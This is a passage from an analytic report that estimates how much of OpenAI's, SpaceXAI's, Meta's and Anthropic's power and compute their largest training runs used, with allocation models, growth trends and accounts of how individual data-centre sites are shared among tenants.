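| Share of a 350 MW fleet | 17% | 26% | 42% |
| Length | 90 days | 122 days | 165 days |
| Energy at full capacity | 126 GWh | 269 GWh | 575 GWh |
| Share of the fleet's energy in 2024 | 4% | 8% | 18% |

GPT-4.5 probably took about a quarter of OpenAI's power while it was training, and about a twelfth over the year. The extremes of the yearly range are less likely than those of the range during training, because they require cluster size and run length to both be at the low end or both be at the high end of their ranges. If the two vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the yearly share was between 5% and 15%.

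The run's share of fleet power also changed during the run, which probably lasted from May to September. If the fleet grew steadily, it had about 290 MW at the start of May and 455 MW at the end of September, so a run using a constant 92 MW would have fallen from 32% of fleet power to 20%.

#### What could move the 26%

The size of the cluster is the largest uncertainty, but the fleet figure is also uncertain. Because of rounding alone, the fleet in mid-2024 could have been anywhere from about 290 to 400 MW, which puts the middle estimate of the share between 23% and 32%. OpenAI's capacity may also have grown in steps. If it grew linearly from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, instead of by a steady percentage, it would have been 400 MW in the middle of the year, and the share would be 23%.

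Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to facility power. If they do, dividing by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 to 1.7 gives a fleet power of roughly 205 to 320 MW, and the largest run's share is 29% to 45%.

Counting the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models lowers GPT-4.5's share of fleet power while its training run was under way. If those chips added 25% to the fleet, the share drops to 21%, and if they added 50%, Epoch AI's upper bound, it drops to about 17%.

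These are all shares of power capacity. If GPT-4.5's chips drew 90% of their rated power and the rest of the fleet averaged 60%, as in the earlier examples, the run used about 35% of the electricity OpenAI was using at the time. The run's share of computing capacity would also be higher than its share of power capacity, at about 32%, because part of the fleet in 2024 was still A100s, which use more power than H100s for the same amount of calculation.

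### Why the spending share is lower

GPT-4.5's training run used 26% of OpenAI's power while it was under way, but GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6% of the company's compute spending in 2024. The run's length explains most of the difference, since it lasted 122 of the year's 366 days. Averaged over the year, its share of power was a little under 9%, or 8.4% after adjusting for the fleet's growth. If the same 92 MW cluster had trained for 90 days, the share over the year would have been 6.2%, and if it had trained for 165 days, 11.4%.

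The two estimates still differ, at 6% and 8%. Both use the same chip-hours for the run, about 185 million, so the difference must come from the size of the fleet. At the $2.12 an hour behind the spending estimate, OpenAI's $6.8 billion would have rented 3.2 billion H100-hours. The disclosed power capacity could have supported only 2.2 billion.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI paid more than $2.12 an hour. An average price of about $3.10 would make the two fleets the same size, and GPT-4.5's run would then have cost about $570 million, or 8.4% of the bill. One-year H100 rentals cost around $3 an hour in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and had fallen to the low $2s by the end of 2024, so a company still on 2023 contracts could have paid about that much. The bill may also have included storage and ordinary servers.

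The gap could have other explanations. Part of the $6.8 billion bill is Epoch AI's guess at how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Without that guess, the bill is $5.8 billion. If OpenAI's true capacity was also at the top of the rounding range, the implied price falls to about $2.30 an hour, close to the assumed price. No public information shows which explanation is right.

The power-based share seems the better of the two for GPT-4.5 because it doesn't depend on a price. It relies on the cluster, the number of days and OpenAI's own fleet figure.

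### Other disagreements between spending and power

Epoch AI built two models of OpenAI's fleet, one based on power and one on spending. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100-equivalents and the power model 384,000. The lower figure is within the spending model's 90% interval of 297,000 to 773,000, so the two estimates are not strictly inconsistent. For the end of 2025 they nearly agree, with 1.64 million from the spending model and 1.74 million from the power model. Epoch AI prefers the power model because the spending model also requires estimating OpenAI's rate of spending on the last day of each year from full-year totals.

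The disagreement is worse for Anthropic. By power, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. By spending, it was much smaller, because its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. (The two companies' bills happen to match if one compares Anthropic's 2025 with OpenAI's 2024.)

Rough arithmetic can check two of Epoch AI's explanations. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 was about 209,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.3 GW. If it grew steadily to 1.4 GW, it averaged about 0.7 GW during 2025, and Anthropic paid about $9.6 billion per gigawatt-year, a third less than OpenAI did. That is possible, because Amazon's and Google's own chips tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. If Anthropic paid as much per gigawatt-year as OpenAI, its fleet averaged only 0.47 GW, which would mean that most of the new capacity arrived in the last months of the year.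 The memo could also be wrong or be counting facility power.

Any future estimate of the share of Anthropic's power that goes to its largest run will depend on the size of its fleet. A 200 MW run in the autumn of 2025 would have taken 14% of a 1.4 GW fleet, but 20% of a 1 GW one. The uncertainty is wider for 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter bill, annualised, is close to $40 billion. That would pay for about 2.7 GW at OpenAI's 2025 price per gigawatt-year, or about 4.1 GW at the lower price that Anthropic may have paid. The true figure could be below both, because half of the quarter's bill was for more expensive short-term capacity.

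### Grok 4

xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity. To get from one to the other, it multiplies the chip-hours by an H100's 700 watts, by 2.03 for the other IT equipment, by a PUE of 1.2, and by three-quarters, because the power that chips draw during training averages about that fraction of their peak.

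Epoch AI scaled up its estimate from xAI's statements about Grok 3, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The estimate gives the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, but neither number separately, so calculating the run's share of power while it was running requires assuming a cluster. By February 2025 xAI had about 200,000 H100s and H200s at its Colossus site in Memphis. The table shows how long the run would have taken on different parts of that cluster, and the share it would have used of the 0.4 GW that SpaceX reports for the end of June.

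| Chips assumed | Days needed | IT power | Share of a 0.4 GW fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68,000 | 150 | 99 MW | 25% |
| 100,000 | 102 | 145 MW | 36% |
| 150,000 | 68 | 218 MW | 54% |
| 200,000 | 51 | 291 MW | 73% |

The top row shows roughly the smallest cluster that could have done all the work from the start of February to the end of June, while the cluster in the bottom row would have filled nearly the whole site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put Colossus at 200,000 chips and 300 MW in March 2025 and called it the world's leading AI supercomputer. xAI had few users to serve compared with OpenAI, so it could give most of one site to a single model for seven weeks. That makes a share above half plausible, but the chip-hours are equally consistent with a slower run on half the site.

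xAI also rented some chips from cloud companies, which are not part of SpaceX's figure. If it had 50,000 H100s elsewhere, a run on 200,000 chips took about 61% of the combined fleet, not 73%.

#### The share over the year

Grok 4's share of the year's energy is easier to calculate, because it depends only on the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. At 1,453 watts per H100, 246 million H100-hours come to 357 GWh of IT capacity. SpaceX's disclosures and Epoch AI's chip counts suggest that the company's own fleet averaged about 0.43 GW over 2025, or 3,800 GWh. Grok 4 took about 9% of that, or about 8% if the rented chips are counted too.

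That is nearly the same as GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's energy in 2024, even though Grok 4 may have taken two or three times as large a share of its developer's power during training. A short run on a large cluster can use as much energy as a long run on a smaller one.

Epoch AI's 310 GWh is an estimate of metered electricity for the whole site, while the 3,800 GWh fleet figure is IT capacity, so the two are not directly comparable. Dividing one by the other still gives 8%, close to the right answer, because the allowance for cooling and the allowance for chips drawing less than their peak nearly cancel. They would not nearly cancel with a less efficient site or a busier cluster.

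A bigger problem is that the estimate may cover more than one run. It includes everything that went into the final model, which may mean separate pretraining and reinforcement learning jobs. If xAI divided the chip-hours equally between the two, each job took 4% to 5% of the year's energy. If both used the same cluster, each would have lasted half as long as a single combined run, and its share of fleet power while running would be unchanged.

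### Meta's unreleased model

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, which draw about 46 MW. The run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, and it used twice as many chips as Meta had used for the largest Llama 3 model.

The main uncertainty here is the size of Meta's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 248,000 H100-equivalents for frontier AI work at the end of 2024, with an interval from half of that to nearly double. They would draw about 360 MW if they were all H100s. Behemoth would have taken 13% of that power, with a range of 7% to 26%. Its share would be about 6% if the fleet included all of Meta's operating AI chips, such as those that recommend posts and advertisements. Either Meta did not say how long the run took or Epoch AI does not report it, so the run's share over the whole year can't be calculated.

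By late 2024 Meta had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models. Assuming that Behemoth used the whole cluster would put the run at 145 MW, or 40% of the fleet's power, which is three times too high.

### The shares by developer

The ranges in the table below reflect uncertainty about the run's size for GPT-4.5, the number of chips for Grok 4, and the fleet for Behemoth. An empty cell means no usable public estimate exists.

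| Developer and run | Run's power | Fleet power | Share while running | Share over the year | Quality of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2024) | 92 MW (58–145) | about 350 MW | 26% (17–42%) | 8% (5–15%) | Run: estimated from evidence about the cluster. Fleet: disclosed, but rounded and interpolated |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4 (2025) | 99–291 MW | 0.4 GW | 25–73% | 8–9%, or about half that for a single job | Run: chip-hours estimated, cluster assumed. Fleet: disclosed, without rented chips |
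| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | 46 MW | about 360 MW | 13% (7–26%) | | Run: chip count disclosed. Fleet: rough estimate |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | | 1.9 GW | | | Fleet: disclosed |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | | about 1.4 GW | | | Fleet: from a competitor |
| Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | | about 1.6 GW | | | Fleet: rough estimate |
| OpenAI, 2026 | | | | | |
| Anthropic, 2026 | | 2.7–4.1 GW in the third quarter, possibly less | | | Fleet: inferred from spending |
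| Google DeepMind, 2026 | | | | | |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 5 (2026) | | under 1.7 GW in September | | | Fleet: disclosed, but includes rented-out chips |

The three runs with figures are not a representative sample. Each is included because its developer, or someone watching its data centres, revealed something about the cluster, which is more likely when a cluster is unusually big. All three also date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4.5's 92 MW would have been 5% of the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but this only compares sizes, because nobody outside the company knows how big its largest run was by then.

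An Anthropic training run that filled all 610 MW of the Indiana campus would have taken about 44% of a 1.4 GW fleet at the end of 2025. That figure is neither an estimate of the largest run's share nor a strict limit on it, because nothing public indicates that Anthropic ever gave the whole campus to one job, and a run could also have used chips at other sites.

Grok 5 would be the easiest of the 2026 cells to fill, because SpaceX already reports its fleet every quarter. A chip count for the run would give the run's power to within perhaps 10% or 20%. The main remaining step would be to subtract the capacity that SpaceX's tenants were using from the fleet total.

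## Models of how developers divide compute, and whether the largest run's share will rise

The three runs with usable figures took very different shares of their developers' power, and disclosures alone aren't enough to work out the share for a run from 2026. The tradeoffs of giving one run more of a developer's chips help explain why the share varies so much and what would change it. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's two flagship models after GPT-4.5, provide a test of this explanation.

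### Dividing a fixed fleet

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of power and three uses for it: its largest run, other research (mostly experiments), and inference for users. Each use has diminishing returns. Doubling the largest run improves the model, but each further doubling costs twice as much as the one before. Researchers test their most promising ideas first and weaker ones later. Inference goes first to the customers who will pay most. A simple formula captures this by treating every doubling of a use as equally valuable:

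value = a × ln(run) + b × ln(other research) + c × ln(inference)

The weights a, b and c measure how much the company gains from doubling the power it gives to the largest run, other research and inference, respectively. The split is best when moving a megawatt from one use to another gains nothing, which happens when a ÷ run = b ÷ other research = c ÷ inference. The largest run's share of the developer's power is then a ÷ (a + b + c). With weights of 3, 3 and 4, the hypothetical developer with 1,000 MW would give 300 MW to the run, 300 MW to other research and 400 MW to inference.

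In this formula, a larger fleet makes the largest run bigger but doesn't change its best share. Missing the best share also loses little value. Moving 100 MW from other research to the run, which would raise the run's share to 40%, would lose as much value as shrinking the whole fleet by 3.5%. Moving 100 MW the other way, which would cut the run's share to 20%, would lose the same amount. Two sensible companies in the same position could therefore choose shares that differ by a factor of two.

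The result changes when one use hits a limit. If the fleet doubles to 2,000 MW but the largest cluster can still supply only 300 MW to one job, the run's share falls to 15%. If instead users never need more than 400 MW of inference, the run gets half of the other 1,600 MW and its share rises to 40%. Cluster size looks like the more realistic limit for now, since Anthropic could not meet customer demand in the first half of 2026.

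The weights on training and inference are hard to estimate. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, cites Erdil (2024), who concluded from a theoretical analysis that training and inference should get roughly equal amounts of compute. A developer can improve its model's answers by training the model more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. If doubling either helps equally, the weights are equal and so are the best amounts of compute for each. EPRI cautions that this does not prove a 50/50 split.

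Companies' own figures vary widely. According to EPRI, Google researchers wrote in 2022 that inference had used about 60% of the company's machine-learning energy over three years and training 40%. That same year, Facebook researchers reported 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments, possibly before the company began training very large language models. For the AI industry as a whole in 2025, Epoch AI estimated a roughly equal split between training, experiments and inference. The training shares in all these figures include every training run, not just the largest.

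### What lowers the share and what raises it

Experiments are useful when developers are unsure which ideas work, especially before a large run. The hypothetical 300 MW run uses 1,200 megawatt-months over four months. If it has a 60% chance of producing a good model, the developer uses an average of 2,000 megawatt-months per success. If smaller trial runs raise the chance to 80%, the developer can use up to 400 megawatt-months on them, a third of the run's compute, without raising that average. This calculation leaves out the months lost to a failed run, which may matter more to a company with rivals. A bigger run justifies proportionally more testing, so the compute used for testing tends to grow with the run.

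Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company was so short of compute that it had to focus, and cited its cancellation of the video generator Sora as an example. Serving paying customers also brings in the money for future chips, so a developer that moved those customers' chips to one training run would have less to spend later.

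Models also go out of date quickly, which limits how long a run is worth continuing. Suppose better chips and algorithms make training faster at a steady rate g per year. If a developer delays the start of a run of length T by a short time d but finishes on the same date, it loses a fraction d ÷ T of its training time and gains a fraction g × d in speed. Starting later therefore gets more training done whenever T is longer than 1 ÷ g. EPRI cites a 2022 estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, which corresponds to training becoming about 2.3 times more efficient each year.

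GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Meta's Llama 405B for 90. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Short runs reduce the largest run's share of a developer's power averaged over the year, but they can raise its share while it is running, because doing the same training compute in half the time takes twice the power.

The main reason to increase the share is that larger runs have kept producing better models. The training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to 2025, and EPRI saw little evidence of a plateau. More efficient algorithms don't obviously weaken this incentive. In the formula above, an algorithm that makes the run three times more effective adds a constant to its value and leaves the best split unchanged. That fits the history EPRI describes, in which algorithms for training language models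 became about three times more efficient each year while spending on training kept rising, and the big US cloud companies raised their AI budgets after DeepSeek trained a competitive model with about a tenth of the usual compute.

Training across several sites could remove the limit that the size of a single cluster puts on a training run. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Longer distances slow communication between the chips and require a lot of fibre-optic cable, but EPRI thinks synchronising sites thousands of miles apart is possible in principle. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need 5 GW of networked clusters by 2027, but gave no concrete plan to build them.

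### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew in 2025 while its flagship model's final training run shrank. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated, from projections in The Information, that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

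Epoch AI attributes this to a new kind of training that gave better returns. Until 2024 most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. Around September 2024 researchers found ways of training models to reason that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling pretraining would add $400 million to the cost and tripling post-training would add $4 million, so a developer in that position should spend additional money on post-training.

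Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, a model needed only about a tenth as much pretraining to reach the same performance, so $20 million of pretraining could replace $200 million. It calls this a rough figure based on limited data. The saving applied only to the final run, because OpenAI had to spend more on experiments to make the methods work.

The low cost of post-training doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or keep adding RL to GPT-5 until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time, experiment compute and good post-training data. Testing a larger model takes longer and costs more, because the model has to work through the training tasks many times. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run,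 but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

The final run's share of research spending probably fell as a result. GPT-4.5's run cost roughly $390 million, which was 8% of the 2024 total but would have been 4% of $9 billion. GPT-5 might have cost more per calculation because RL uses chips less efficiently. If GPT-5 had used as many calculations as GPT-4.5, with half of them for RL at the middle utilisation in Denain and Wu's main text, it would have cost about $640 million, or 7%. The much lower utilisation in their appendix would raise that to about 18%. But GPT-5 almost certainly used fewer calculations than GPT-4.5, so a fall is more likely. Another OpenAI run in 2025 could have been larger than GPT-5's.

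Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, reversing the recent decline, unless a shortage of data or training tasks prevented it. It reasoned that developers can at first scale up post-training while adding little to the total, but once post-training matches pretraining, tripling it roughly doubles the compute for the whole run. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that begins at 1% of pretraining catches up in eight months.

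### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Brockman told Stratechery that it was "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive that identifies the chips as Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200. The article's text describes them as 100,000 server racks, but that can't be right, because 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would need about 15 GW, far more than OpenAI's whole fleet.

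At 2,090 watts of IT power per GB200, 100,000 GPUs need 209 MW. OpenAI has not said when the run took place. If it ran during the first half of 2026, the earlier estimates from spending imply that the fleet grew from 1.9 GW to between 2.6 and 3.3 GW over the run. The run would have taken about 11% of the fleet's power at the start of the year and 6% to 8% by the middle. With 150,000 GPUs, the range would be about 10% to 17%.

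| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000–100,000 H100s (middle 63,000) | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs |
| IT power | 92 MW | 209 MW for 100,000 GPUs |
| Computing capacity | 63,000 H100-equivalents | 253,000 H100-equivalents |
| Share of fleet power while running | 26% | 6–11%, if it ran in early 2026 |
| Share over the year, for a 122-day run | 8% | 2–3% |

Epoch AI's prediction about compute was probably correct. Astra's cluster had about four times the capacity of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster, so at the same utilisation it would have matched GPT-4.5's total training compute in about a month. But the largest run's share fell by more than half, because OpenAI's fleet had grown much faster than the run.

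Brockman's remark also implies an upper limit on the size of OpenAI's earlier runs, including any for models it abandoned. If none of them used more than 100,000 GPUs, a run at the end of 2025 used at most about 11% of the power of OpenAI's 1.9 GW fleet, or 12% if it ran on GB300 chips, which draw slightly more power.

The cluster for the next run could be much larger. PC Gamer reported plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. At the GB200's power draw, they would need about 840 MW, or 15% to 23% of the estimated power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026. A run on those chips alone could use at most that share, and would use less if OpenAI divided them between several jobs.

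### Growth rates in compute and power

A longer record of runs gives a similar picture, though its compute and power trends seem to conflict at first. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. EPRI's figure, which starts in 2018, is 4.2 times a year. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the largest run's share of compute seems to be rising. But the power of the largest runs grew only about 2.2 times a year, while OpenAI's fleet power tripled, so the largest run's share of power seems to be falling.

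| Growth per year | Largest runs | OpenAI's fleet | Run's growth ÷ fleet's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 4.2–5× | about 4× | 1.05–1.25 |
| Power | 2.2× | about 3× | 0.73 |

The measures differ because a run's total calculations depend on how long it lasts, and its power does not. EPRI relates the two like this:

growth in power = growth in calculations ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

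In EPRI's example, calculations grow fourfold, runs get 26% longer and chips get 40% more efficient, so power rises to about 2.3 times its earlier level (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)). Chip efficiency has little effect on the run's share of the fleet, because the rest of the fleet gets better chips too. Run length affects that share only when it is measured over the year.

The power row therefore tracks the share while running, which falls by about 27% a year at these rates. The calculations row tracks the share over the year, which also depends on how long the run lasts. Frontier runs have been getting about 50% longer each year since 2018. Multiplying the yearly change in the share while running (0.73) by this growth in length (1.5) gives 1.1, within the range in the calculations row. With the slower 26% growth in length that EPRI found for a wider set of models, the result is 0.92. On these trends,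 the share over the year has been roughly flat.

Spending data also suggests that the largest run's share is rising. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, slightly faster than OpenAI's compute bill, which has roughly tripled each year.

These trends overstate the share of power used by OpenAI's recent runs. If the share had fallen 27% a year from GPT-4.5's 26% in mid-2024, it would be 14% in mid-2026, compared with 6% to 11% for Astra. If the two runs were about two years apart, the power of OpenAI's largest known run grew by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, or somewhat more if Astra used well over 100,000 GPUs. The industry trend also includes runs by other companies, such as xAI, whose Grok models set the record for power in 2025. The fleet trend covers only two years at one developer, and little public data exists on the training compute of closed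 models after early 2025.

The fall in the largest run's share of power while it is running may not last. EPRI expects run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year until 2030. If developers keep increasing training compute at the same rate, the run's power would have to grow faster, at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, though they might accept slower growth in compute instead. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 GW at the end of the year, the fleet is growing about 2.5 times a year. At those rates, the run's share of power would change by between −12% and +16% a year.

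In the longer term, developers' fleets can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80% within five years. Their fleets would then grow only about as fast as the industry, whose power EPRI expects to grow by 60% to 70% a year. If the largest runs still doubled in power every year, they would have to use a rising share of each developer's power.

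### Shares implied by forecasts

EPRI forecasts that the largest training run will grow faster than total US AI capacity. It estimated that the largest runs used 100 to 150 MW in 2025, when US AI capacity was about 5 GW, so one run took 2% to 3% of the country's total. For 2030, it forecast runs of 4 to 16 GW and a US total of more than 50 GW. At 50 GW, one run would take 8% to 32%.

These are shares of a whole country's AI capacity, so they provide little direct evidence about any one developer. If a developer had 10 GW in 2030, a fifth of the US total, a 4 GW run would take 40% of its fleet and a 16 GW run wouldn't fit. To run a 16 GW job on half its fleet, a developer would need 32 GW, which is nearly two-thirds of US capacity if all its sites were in the US. EPRI considers the high end of its range less likely and does not know whether the power for a 10 GW run could be available by 2030.

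Smaller training runs also need power, which makes the high end even harder to reach. EPRI cites a forecast by researchers at Epoch AI that total training compute in 2030 could be about five times that of the largest run. If power use were proportional to compute and all the runs overlapped, training would need a total of 20 GW with a 4 GW largest run and 80 GW with a 16 GW one. The 80 GW total is more than the 50 GW projected for the whole US.

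EPRI expects the largest runs to reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028, which would be 8% to 17% of 12 GW at OpenAI. EPRI's figures include cooling and losses, while OpenAI's are probably IT power. With a PUE of 1.2, the comparable share is about 7% to 14%, which is similar to Astra's and well below GPT-4.5's.

#### The allocation in AI 2027

AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research, includes a forecast of how a leading developer would divide its compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast". The shares below are of the developer's total compute.

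| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean assigns the whole training row, 40% of compute in 2024, to one model at a time, but his own examples for that year imply a smaller share. He describes a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months and RL on the same number for two and a half months. Together those would use 22% of a fleet that averaged 250,000 H100s over the year, and the pretraining run alone would use 13%.

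The 2026 figure also looks too high. In Dean's forecast, the leading developer averages the equivalent of 4 million H100s that year, and 40% of that is 1.6 million. Astra's cluster had about a sixth of that computing power if it contained 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI may have been running other large jobs at the same time, so 40% could still be right for all its training runs combined.

Dean's 4% for experiments in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the evidence that final runs take a minority of R&D compute. He may count large trial runs as training, which would explain part of the gap. The direction of his forecast is more useful than its starting point. He expects that as AI systems do more of the research, ideas will become plentiful and the compute to test them scarce, so developers will move chips from training and customers to experiments. In the formula above, this raises the weight on other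 research and lowers the largest run's share. The leading developer in his forecast uses about 10 GW at the end of 2027, so the 20% for training would be 2 GW, the top of EPRI's range for 2028.

Whether compute for experiments limits progress in algorithms is unsettled. One objection is that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If researchers needed experiments close to the size of the largest run, they could run fewer of them each year, and progress should have slowed. But an individual developer can avoid this reduction while its own fleet grows quickly. If a useful test takes a thousandth of the largest run's compute, 500 tests cost half as much as that run, whether it costs $1 million or $100 million. If their fleets stopped growing faster than the world's supply, developers would have to run fewer large tests, learn more from small ones, or let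 the largest run grow more slowly.

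## How sites are used in practice, and how to read a reported campus size

A developer's chips sit at particular sites, some sites have several tenants, and the work can change between day and night. The allocation models leave this out and treat the fleet as a single pool of power. A few reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how individual sites were used, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had held back a large run. None of these accounts includes a meter reading, but they give some idea of how much a site's power can differ from that of a training run there.

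### Project Rainier

Amazon built Project Rainier to supply Anthropic with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that Claude was running on a million of these chips and that the project needed roughly 1 GW. Rainier covers more than one campus, and a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that it spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi.

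At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts per chip, a million chips need about 870 MW of IT power, so the "roughly 1 GW" is either rounded or includes cooling. An Amazon engineer gave the project's computing speed as 1,300 exaflops, which is a million times the chip's peak speed, so this figure, like the power figure, describes capacity.

The Indiana site had about 700,000 of these chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon site in Mississippi held the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. If the Mississippi chips are also Trainium2, there were about 300,000 of them, and the two sites together account for the million. The Pennsylvania site was therefore probably small at the time, unless one of the estimates is too high.

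Albergotti reports that most of Rainier's chips served users, and that Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused training during the day, when demand rose. Albergotti doesn't attribute this to anyone, so it is weaker evidence than a company statement would be.

A schedule like this makes it harder to work out a run's energy use from its dates. A job that needs 1,000 hours of computing takes 42 days without a break but 100 days at ten hours a night. Someone who knew only the nightly job's start and end dates would think it occupied its chips for 27% of the year instead of 11%. If it used 300 MW while running, it would average 125 MW over each 24 hours.

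Anthropic probably didn't schedule its largest run this way. The job would take more than twice as long, the software would have to save and reload the model every day, and developers have good reasons to finish big runs quickly. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere, and could have trained on those around the clock. The evening jobs at Rainier may have been smaller runs or experiments.

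Rainier also shows that the mix of work at one site can differ a lot from the developer's overall mix. About 56% of Anthropic's 2025 compute bill reportedly went to training, yet most chips at Rainier, its biggest project, were doing inference. Both can be true if the other sites did mostly research. For example, if Rainier was 0.87 GW of a 1.4 GW fleet and 60% of it served users, inference at Rainier alone would take 37% of the fleet's power. If inference took 44% in total, the remaining sites spent only about a fifth of their power on it. This estimate is rough because it compares a bill for the whole year with the fleet at the end of it.

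### The Colossus rentals

SpaceX owns two large sites near Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II. In the passage of its filing that Willison quotes, SpaceX describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while giving Anthropic access to capacity at both sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee while capacity ramped up in May and June 2026. Either party can cancel with 90 days' notice, although The Indian Express (2026) reports that this applies only after initial periods that end in early 2027.

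According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's deal covers all of the first site, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of the second. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, and to provide capacity to Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, for $150 million a month.

The prices give a rough idea of how much power the tenants use. If Google's GPUs are Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they need about 230 MW and cost about $3,300 a month per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month pays for about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus accounts for 280,000 of them, which leaves about 100,000 at Colossus II. Those would need about 80 MW if they are Blackwell chips. Reflection AI's capacity would need nearly 40 MW.

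| Tenant | Basis | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of Colossus | Chip count | 350 MW |
| Anthropic, part of Colossus II | Price, at Google's rate | 80 MW |
| Google, from October 2026 | Chip count | 230 MW |
| Reflection AI | Price, at Google's rate | 40 MW |
| Total | | 700 MW |

SpaceX reported a nameplate capacity of 1.7 GW in September, so SpaceXAI would have about 1 GW left for its own work. Anthropic may have negotiated a different price from Google's, so its part of Colossus II could easily be half or twice the estimate. The total would change much less, because most of it comes from chip counts. A 200 MW run would use 12% of SpaceX's nameplate capacity but 20% of the capacity left for SpaceXAI.

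Grok 5's power is harder to estimate. SpaceX had 1.0 GW at Colossus and Colossus II at the end of March. Subtracting 0.35 GW for Colossus leaves 0.65 GW at Colossus II, although Epoch AI's chip counts for that site in April imply only about 0.47 GW. Subtracting Anthropic's estimated 80 MW leaves at most 0.4 to 0.6 GW for a run that stayed at Colossus II in May. After SpaceX rented out Colossus, Colossus II was nearly all of SpaceXAI's remaining fleet, so the upper bound on Grok 5's share is close to 100%, which does not narrow the estimate.

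The rental shows that SpaceXAI didn't need Colossus for its largest run after May. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used both sites in full before then, so the company gave up about a third of its own capacity in the middle of training a flagship model.

### Astra at Abilene

Public figures exist for both GPT-6 Astra's training run and the site that hosted it. The run was OpenAI's largest ever and took place at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Stargate is OpenAI's programme of large data centres, and Epoch AI describes the campus at Abilene, Texas, as the only one in operation.

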